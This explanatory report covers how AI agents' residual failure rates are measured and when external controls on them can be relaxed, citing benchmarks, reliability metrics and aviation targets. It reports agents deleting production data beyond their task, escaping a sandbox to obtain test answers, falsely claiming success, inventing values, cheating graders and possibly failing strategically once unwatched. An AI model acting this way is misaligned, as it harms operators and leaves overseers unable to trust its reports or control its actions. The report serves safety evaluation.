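# Measuring residual failure rates of AI agents and deciding when external controls can be relaxed

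## What a residual failure rate is and what external controls do

An AI agent is a language model that completes tasks over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system. Agents still fail sometimes after their developers have trained and tested them, so companies that use them add external controls, which are safeguards outside the model that limit, check or reverse what it does. The residual failure rate is how often an agent still fails, per stated unit of use, with a stated set of controls in place. A company may want to drop a control because approvals slow the work or reviewers cost money, but it first has to estimate how the residual failure rate would change.

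### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane published the next day, gives the sequence of events. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, the separate copy of a system where developers try out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single delete command. The deletion took nine seconds. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), which draws on an interview with Crane,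 reports that the volume name was the same in staging and production.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Crane had configured it with explicit safety rules. He had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full authority over the account, and Railway's interface ran the command without asking for confirmation. The backups appeared to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within about 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

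The simplest fix is a token that permits only domain changes. The delete command would then have failed, whatever reasoning led to it. Crane wrote that Railway gave customers no way to narrow a token. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens did exist, though he conceded that the set-up flow didn't make the choice obvious. The project tokens he describes limit access by project and environment, not by operation, so a token limited to staging could not have deleted production data, but one issued for managing production domains might have.

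A confirmation prompt seems less certain to have prevented the deletion, because the volume name was the same in both environments and a person could easily have approved the deletion on the same wrong assumption. A delay would have made the mistake harmless. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the interface the agent used deleted immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too.

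### Failures, severity and exposure

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to finish. A step is a move within the run, such as a tool call. A task failure is a run that does not accomplish the task as instructed. A harmful action is a failure that causes damage beyond leaving the task undone, such as deleting data or making a wrong payment.

Success scores don't separate the two kinds of failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One misnames a folder when it fails, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. A run can also reach the right result in the wrong way, as when an airline agent changes a booking correctly after skipping the identity check. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore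 recommends measuring the whole run, not only its result.

Severity is how much damage a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues, who propose twelve reliability metrics in all, combine frequency and severity in the classical way:

risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The first factor is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a stated constraint. The second is the average severity of those breaches, counting a low-severity breach as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. On this scale, an agent that commits a low-severity breach in 1 task out of 100 scores the same as one that commits a high-severity breach in 1 out of 400. Many companies would not accept the second agent in place of the first. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* observes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. An average over all of them is a poor measure of the catastrophic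 ones. Rabanser and colleagues recognize this problem, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in safety as a violation of a hard constraint.

A failure rate can't be interpreted without its exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted. Suppose an agent takes one harmful action per 10,000 tasks. A person who gives it 20 tasks a day can expect one such action about every 500 days, while a provider that runs a million tasks a day can expect 100 every day. The same rate is one per 500,000 steps if the average task takes 50 steps, or one per 1,000 hours if the average task takes six minutes.

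A failure rate also depends on what is counted as one failure. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. This incident is one failure when counting by run but 48,000 when counting by file.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents don't yet fit this definition, for three reasons:

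- People disagree about what counts as a failure, as with the skipped identity check.
- Nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will meet, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to compute a rate.
- The operating conditions drift as software, data and users change.

Evaluators can still measure a failure rate, but the result applies to the definition of failure, mix of tasks, environment and controls they used, and it may not hold if any of these changes.

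### Failure targets in aviation and industry

The best-known target is aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets a maximum probability for each class of failure severity.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
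| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the acceptable frequency by a factor of 100. A single target for all failures would be either far too loose for crashes or far too strict for extra paperwork in the cockpit. The 0.25-to-1 severity weights differ by only a factor of four, while the FAA's limits for minor and catastrophic failures differ by a factor of a million. The imaginary agent with one harmful action per 1,000 hours would be at aviation's limit for minor failures. That rate might be acceptable if the harmful actions are misfiled documents, but it would be intolerable if they are lost databases.

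The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when the British regulators certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 distinct ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, so each has a limit of one per billion hours. The limit for all of them together is 100 times higher.

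The FAA also warns that meeting the number is not enough, and requires that no single failure, however unlikely, lead to catastrophe. A similar rule for data would have prohibited the PocketOS setup regardless of the error rate, because one command deleted both the live database and the backups the company could see.

Industrial plants use a similar scale of four safety integrity levels. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* puts the lowest level at between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million hours, and the highest at between one per 100 million hours and one per billion hours. The standards body IEC (2022) assigns levels to safety functions rather than machines, for example to opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The required level depends on how bad a rupture would be and how often one would happen without that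 function. For an agent, the equivalent would be a target failure rate for deleting production data without approval and a looser one for naming folders badly.

### The main kinds of external control

Plant engineers classify safeguards by how they act on a failure. In guidance from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, interlocks block an action that could start a hazard, alarms alert an operator, and trips detect that the plant has left its safe limits and bring it back. External controls on AI agents can be classified in much the same way.

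| Control | What it does | Prevents, detects or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Restrict the data and operations that the agent's credentials can reach | Prevents |
| Sandbox | Confines the agent to an environment cut off from live systems | Prevents damage outside it |
| Approval prompt | Holds an action until a person accepts it | Prevents |
| Automated monitor | Checks the agent's actions with a program or a second model | Detects, and prevents if it can block an action in time |
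| Human review | Puts the agent's work before a person | Detects, and prevents if it comes before the work takes effect |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier state, from a backup or by undoing a delayed deletion | Repairs |

A written instruction to the model is not an external control, because it is part of the agent's input and the agent may or may not follow it. Crane called such prompts "advisory, not enforcing", and his own case supports this.

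Controls have their own failure rates. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system, a plant operator fails to take the correct action about 1 time in 10, or 1 in 100 at best. Those figures come from people answering alarms in control rooms, so they are only a rough guide for people approving agents' actions. People may well pay less attention to agents' work. Aquino cites a study which found that managers review a document less carefully when they believe an "AI employee" produced it.

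Sandboxes can also fail. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several cases from that summer. In one, two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Rollback can restore a database, but it can't undo the disclosure of a leaked document.

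Combining controls helps only to the extent that they fail independently. If a monitor misses 1 harmful action in 10 and a reviewer also misses 1 in 10, together they miss 1 in 100, provided the reviewer is no more likely to miss the actions the monitor missed than any others. HSE asks plants to show such independence through physical separation or different technology. A monitor built on a language model may share blind spots with the agent it watches, in which case multiplying the rates gives too low a figure. At PocketOS, the ordinary backups became unavailable along with the volume, but the disaster copies that Railway kept at another site did not depend on that volume.

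### Three rates, one of them seldom observed

An agent under controls has at least three failure rates: its rate alone, its rate with all controls in place, and its rate after someone removes one of them. IEC illustrates the first two with a plant where a fatal accident would happen about once in 10 years without a safety function. A function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces the frequency to once in 800 years, but the accident would be just as deadly.

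Deciding whether to relax a control requires the third rate, which can't be calculated from the first two. Suppose an agent would cause harm in 1,000 out of a million tasks with no controls, and in 10 with permission limits and a human reviewer. These measurements fit several outcomes if the company removes the reviewer. The count stays at 10 if the permission limits were already stopping everything the reviewer would have caught. It rises to 100 if each control independently stops nine out of ten harmful actions, and to 1,000 if the permission limits were stopping nothing.

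The second rate is the easiest to observe, since a company can count the incidents it notices in ordinary use. Tests in a simulated environment with the controls off approximate the first. To observe the third directly, someone has to remove the control from a working system and measure the damage that follows. A log of what the reviewer rejected can narrow the range of estimates for the third rate, at least if someone checks which of those actions another control would have stopped anyway. But the log won't show how people behave once the reviewer is gone. They may give the agent riskier tasks, or check less because the record has been so good.

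A good record doesn't necessarily show that an agent can work without review. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their output before it takes effect. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone.

These comparisons also assume that the agent behaves the same way with or without the control. Random errors fit this assumption, since a reviewer's presence barely changes how often a model misreads a volume name. Strategic failures violate it because they depend on whether the agent expects a check. They can be absent from every supervised run and appear when supervision ends, so ordinary failure counts cannot rule them out.

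## Repeating tasks to see how consistently an agent succeeds

To estimate how often an agent fails, evaluators usually run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known answers, and count the failures. Most agent benchmarks report a single run per task. One run can't show whether the agent would succeed again, because an agent can behave differently each time under the same conditions. Repeating every task shows how much the outcome varies and whether the agent keeps failing on the same tasks, in which case a company may need a control only for those.

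### The test procedure

Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University, presented their tests at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their procedure amounts to seven steps:

1. Choose the tasks. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference answer. The other benchmark simulates customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents talk to a customer played by a language model and change orders or bookings in a database. Rabanser and colleagues ran 165 GAIA questions and 26 τ-bench airline tasks. Test tasks should also be as long as the real ones, since success falls with length.
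2. Fix the agent's tools and settings, because any change in them would look like inconsistency. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. They attribute the variation that remained to causes such as rounding differences and server load.
3. Run each task several times. They ran each one five times.
4. Vary the wording and the environment without changing the right answer. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. The team also changed data formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM.
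5. Inject faults, which means making tools fail on purpose. They set a 20% chance of a fault on each tool call.
6. Record confidence. After each run, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how sure it was of its result.
7. Grade the outcome and the severity separately. For τ-bench, a program compares the final database with the expected one. GPT-4o then read the record of each run, looked for broken constraints such as a skipped identity check, and scored how serious the errors were.

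### pass@k and pass^k

Two statistics summarize repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate several attempts and keep one that passes the tests. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every attempt has to be right.

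If c out of n runs of a task succeed, these formulas estimate both without bias:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task. There are ten ways to pick two of the runs, and six of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but squaring overestimates pass^2 on average. The evaluator averages the per-task estimates over all tasks. Since k can't be larger than n, five runs per task are too few to estimate pass^8 this way.

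In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was under 25%. This is still far higher than the 2% (0.61^8) expected if all the tasks were equally hard, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also warns that real results often depart from this power formula, but it attributes the departure to runs that are not independent. Differences between tasks are enough to cause the departure in an average, even when runs are independent.

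*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs from variation between tasks. Repeating the same tasks reduces the uncertainty about those tasks, but reducing the uncertainty about the rest of the work the agent might do requires testing it on more tasks.

### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both succeed in 90% of runs but differ in consistency. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while a predictable agent always solves 90% of the tasks and always fails the other 10%.

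| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |

The predictable agent is usually easier to deploy. Once the company knows which task the agent fails, it can give that task to a person, or keep an approval prompt for that task and remove it for the others. The erratic agent can fail on any task, so a reviewer has to check every run to catch the one in ten that fails.

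This advantage depends on recognizing the failing task when it arrives. If the agent fails on bookings paid for with two cards, a simple rule can pick those out. If the failing tasks have nothing visible in common, knowing that the agent fails them consistently does little to predict which untested tasks it will fail.

The erratic agent is the better choice when an easy check detects failures and a failed attempt does no damage. A second attempt then raises its success rate from 90% to 99%, whereas the predictable agent would fail again. Writing code with good tests may meet both conditions, but deleting a database doesn't.

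Real agents fall somewhere in between. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 programming tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, three times each, for 63 runs in total. It succeeded in 58 runs. Three of the five failures were on one task, which it never solved, and the other two were on one or two other tasks, so the agent solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. Its pass^3 is therefore 86% or 90%, compared with 78% if every task had been equally hard. On this small test, Fable 5.1 looks more like the predictable agent.

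### What the Princeton team found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They grouped their twelve metrics into four dimensions and scaled each metric from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metrics | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, same use of time and money | Little improvement |
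| Robustness | Accuracy kept despite faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Near the maximum for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Calibration improved; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Compliance with constraints, severity of violations | Fewer violations |

Accuracy rose on both τ-bench and GAIA, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The team suggests that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make it easier for agents to behave consistently.

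Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the metric is only useful next to accuracy. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, shows an agent with 17% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.80, not far below the top score of 0.87. Five runs also make an erratic agent look steadier than it is. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would score 0.20 on average instead of 0, because a handful of runs often agree by luck.

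Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents also tended to choose a similar mix of actions each time but vary the order. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, by contrast, Yagubyan (2026) found that agents mostly used the same tools in the same order (similarity score 0.87) but varied more in the details they passed to those tools (0.69). The tasks and measures differ, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The variation Yagubyan found seems more worrying for external controls, because an approval rule that checks only which tool an agent is using would treat a staging volume and a production volume the same way.

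The robustness metrics divide accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy. Most models score close to 1 for faults, but the test was fairly gentle. The test software retries a failed call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%, so a fault reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls. Nine in ten injected faults are explicit errors such as timeouts or refused connections. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when it is explicit in the tool's output, but mostly invent values when there is no sign of the failure in their input. Incomplete or empty data would therefore be a harder test, but those faults were rare here. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, with marked drops for several models on GAIA.

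Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches actual success. The evaluator sorts runs into bins by confidence and computes

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of runs in bin) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

An agent that is 90% confident but right 55% of the time has a gap of 0.35 in that bin. Discrimination measures whether confidence separates good runs from bad ones:

discrimination = (success–failure pairs with higher confidence in the success) / (all success–failure pairs)

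A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that states 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to decide which runs to check. The Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures.

A company that wants to review only low-confidence runs needs good discrimination. On τ-bench, setting aside the low-confidence runs hardly raised the accuracy of the rest for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly well. Setting them aside worked better on GAIA, but newer models showed no clear improvement there, and some did worse than their predecessors.

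The safety score is one minus the risk defined in the previous section:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Newer models broke fewer constraints, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the other three dimensions and excludes safety. If safety were a fourth component, an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would lose only 0.0025 points overall, and a gain of 0.01 in consistency would cancel the loss. The separate safety score can also be misleadingly reassuring. The second-ranked agent on the dashboard scores 0.97 even though it violates a constraint in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity just above medium. The severity scale is also lenient, because the GPT-4o judge is instructed to rate exposure of personal data as high, but the formula counts it as medium.

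The dashboard still listed the same 15 models in late November 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it has no results for later models such as Fable 5.1. It describes two corrections made since the first draft of the paper. In *New Paper*, their post about that draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The old formula gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all agree, so those scores are the share of tasks with unanimous runs. With the new formula, the dashboard's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

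The other correction dealt with leaked answers on GAIA. Agents could open a file that contained the answer, learn the benchmark's name from a file path, or find copies of the answers online. The team closed all three routes. Their main conclusion held after both corrections. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

### Does high accuracy make reliability redundant?

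Perhaps developers should just make models more capable, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested agents on finding the root causes of faults, with three runs per case. Most of the benefit of replacing the weaker model, Luna, with the stronger Sol was greater consistency. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

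The corrected consistency formula also supports the objection. An agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so the metric adds very little when accuracy is as high as 99%.

Rabanser and colleagues reply in their appendix that the objection is correct only if accuracy is perfect. The most accurate agent on their dashboard averages 80%, and they expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can differ as much as the erratic agent and the predictable one. High accuracy on the original instructions also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on reworded ones.

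In their post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that high-stakes unsupervised work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops mattering. They doubt that agents are on track for this, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They note that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't believe progress will be linear.

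The reply seems right for agents at 80% accuracy, but there is less reason to measure outcome consistency separately as agents improve. Measuring severity remains just as important, because a provider that runs a million tasks a day at 99.9% accuracy still has 1,000 failures a day, and whether it can do without a reviewer depends on how severe those failures are.

### Faulty answer keys

All of these metrics depend on correct grading. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) went through τ-bench task by task and found many errors. In one airline task, the answer key required the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task. Other tasks had instructions that were too vague, such as a request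 to pay with "the credit card" from a customer who had two.

The original benchmark has 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of them because of such faults. Cuadron and colleagues instead repaired the benchmark and tested three models on both versions of the airline tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
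| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. Some of the increase may come from the clearer instructions rather than the corrected answers. Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, reports in *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice* that it has since fixed many of the original tasks, so older and newer scores may not be comparable.

A wrong answer key distorts more than accuracy. If an agent handles a task properly in all five runs, with high confidence, but the grader marks every run as a failure, the agent looks overconfident and seems unable to do the task. A company might then add a control that the task doesn't need. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full benchmark with the 26 sound tasks, almost every agent had better predictability and safety on the sound tasks. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which makes sense because five correct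 runs wrongly marked as failures still count as perfectly consistent.

Graders also pass runs that they should fail. In τ-bench, an agent can return an order without the customer's confirmation and still pass, because the final database is correct. *Veritas* (2026) examined the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and found 24 airline tasks in which the right solution changes nothing in the database. On those tasks, the grader can't distinguish a correct run from an agent that did nothing at all. (That this is also 24 tasks is a coincidence.)

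Wrong passes are more dangerous than wrong failures for someone deciding whether to relax a control, because they make the failure rate look too low. They also get less attention. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes how two language models audited the airline tasks using the transcript, the policy and the answer key. The models had to judge whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, but they were instructed to stop if the run had passed, so the audit could only find wrongly failed runs. Grader error also limits how low a failure rate anyone can claim to have measured.

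The grading method can shape a research finding. Cuadron and colleagues report that each extra or missing action that changes records cuts the odds of success by up to 96%, while extra or missing lookups matter much less. This difference is partly a result of the grading method, since only actions that change records can alter the final database. The grading method doesn't affect the finding that such actions make up 14–18% of all steps. An approval prompt limited to them would interrupt the agent about once every six steps.

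### False reports of success

Writing a program that checks the final state of a system takes work, but relying on the agent's closing message instead can miss most failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task and the state of the system contradicts it. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated personal apps, false successes made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. Typically the agent had read some data, changed nothing and declared the task done.

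Using a second language model as the grader doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same study found that these graders treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, and false reports contain that kind of language. On AppWorld, long and complicated sequences of actions also misled the graders. It's safer to grade from the state of the system and store the agent's claim separately, so that evaluators can count how often the two disagree.

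False reports also occur outside benchmarks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says "the tests pass" after the program that runs the tests has crashed. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary would approve that work.

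An agent's honesty in one setting may not carry over to another. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The rate of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the missing tool contributed. Permission limits also take tools away from agents, so a company that tightens permissions should check whether its agents start claiming to have finished work they can no longer do.

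## How success falls as tasks get longer

An agent that rarely fails on short tasks can fail on most long ones, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, the agent completes n steps with probability

S = p^n

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. If p is the success rate per step, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore makes the task it can complete half the time about ten times longer.

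Real agents depart from this formula because they can recover from errors, and because one error can make the next more likely.

### Recovery, and errors that breed errors

Many errors don't ruin a task. A coding agent that mistypes a command usually sees an error message and tries again. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and it completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%. Some errors can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a database, and for those the formula that ignores repair may be more accurate.

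Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether language models make more errors after they have already made some, using a long but simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Even models that were almost perfect on a single turn became less accurate over many turns, though larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones.

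Part of the decline could simply come from the growing amount of text a model has to process. To separate that from the effect of past mistakes, the researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers in the history with wrong ones. Models made more mistakes on later turns when the history contained more errors, even though it was no longer than before. Making the models larger didn't solve this problem, but it mostly disappeared in models that reason at length before they answer.

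When one error leads to others, flawless runs can be more common than the formula predicts for the same average error rate. Take an agent that averages one error per 100 steps. If the errors are independent, 37% of 100-step runs have none. If they come in bursts of five, bursts average one per 500 steps, and about 82% of runs have no errors. However, bursts make recovery harder and probably increase the damage in the runs that fail. An error rate measured on short tests will also be too low for long runs in which the agent has already made mistakes.

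### A million steps without an error

Checking every step can almost stop errors from compounding. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, that got about 0.2% of moves wrong, so one unchecked pass through the puzzle would have contained roughly 2,000 errors.

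MAKER gave each move to a fresh agent, which saw the strategy and the current position but no long history of earlier mistakes. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to go with errors. It then kept asking for answers until one move was ahead of every other by three votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

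P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. With p = 99.8% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 120 million moves, which gives a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle. MAKER did finish it without an error.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step and the errors are reasonably independent. In the PocketOS case, several copies of the model could easily have voted for the same deletion, because they would all have seen the same misleading volume name. Most real work is also harder to divide into small steps with one right answer each, and it seldom has a known strategy.

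### How METR measures a time horizon

Counting steps is a good way to measure the length of a puzzle, but in ordinary work the number of steps depends on how the agent does the task. The research nonprofit METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. In METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

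METR first times people on the tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people average about five years of relevant experience but don't know the particular project. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new contractor two hours, though an employee who knows the code might need much less.

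The length of a task is the geometric mean of how long successful human attempts took, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes that people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. Leaving out those attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

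METR then runs the agent six times on each task. Language models and keyword searches help to flag runs in which the agent may have cheated the grader, and human reviewers check those runs and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, T50 is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's first estimates for GPT-5, an August 2025 model, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

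A time horizon describes the difficulty of a single task, measured by how long the task takes people. It is not how long an agent can work without supervision, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Repeating a task does not make it longer, so METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. In a failure rate, those 1,000 repetitions count as exposure.

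### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

Few companies would remove a control from an agent that fails one task in five, so they would want to know the horizon at 99% reliability or higher. METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. The result would also depend heavily on the method of analysis and on any broken tasks. If the answer key is wrong for 2 tasks out of 100, even a perfect agent scores only 98%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so, but a company can't work out today's 99% horizon from that pace.

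Tasks of the same length also differ widely in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them. GPT-5's pass^6 near its horizon was therefore at least about a third, and the specific task would have predicted the outcome much better than its length. Six successes in six runs are still weak evidence of reliability on any single task, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run gets six in a row 53% of the time.

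### Different curves for rare failures

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, measured in human time, is the same however far the agent has got. Success then halves each time the task gets longer by T50:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

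This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Under it, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The 99.9% horizon is a tenth of the 99% horizon.

Applied to GPT-5's first estimates, the two curves give quite different success rates (β is about 0.81 in the logistic curve):

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
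|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 2 minutes | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| About 9 hours | 6% | 24% |

GPT-5's 99% horizon is about 2 minutes under constant hazard and about 30 seconds under the logistic curve. A company that gave it 1,000 two-minute tasks would expect 10 failures under constant hazard and 31 under the logistic curve.

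A constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, well above METR's 25. This gap is weaker evidence against Ord's model than it seems, because METR read both horizons off its logistic curve, so the 25 minutes partly reflects the choice of curve. Other curves pass through the same 50% and 80% points, including a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose hazard rate changes with age and which gives a 99% horizon of only 14 seconds. Results near 50% success can't show which curve is right for rare failures. Distinguishing a 99.0% success rate from 99.7% on 30-second tasks would take hundreds of runs, on tasks without grading errors.

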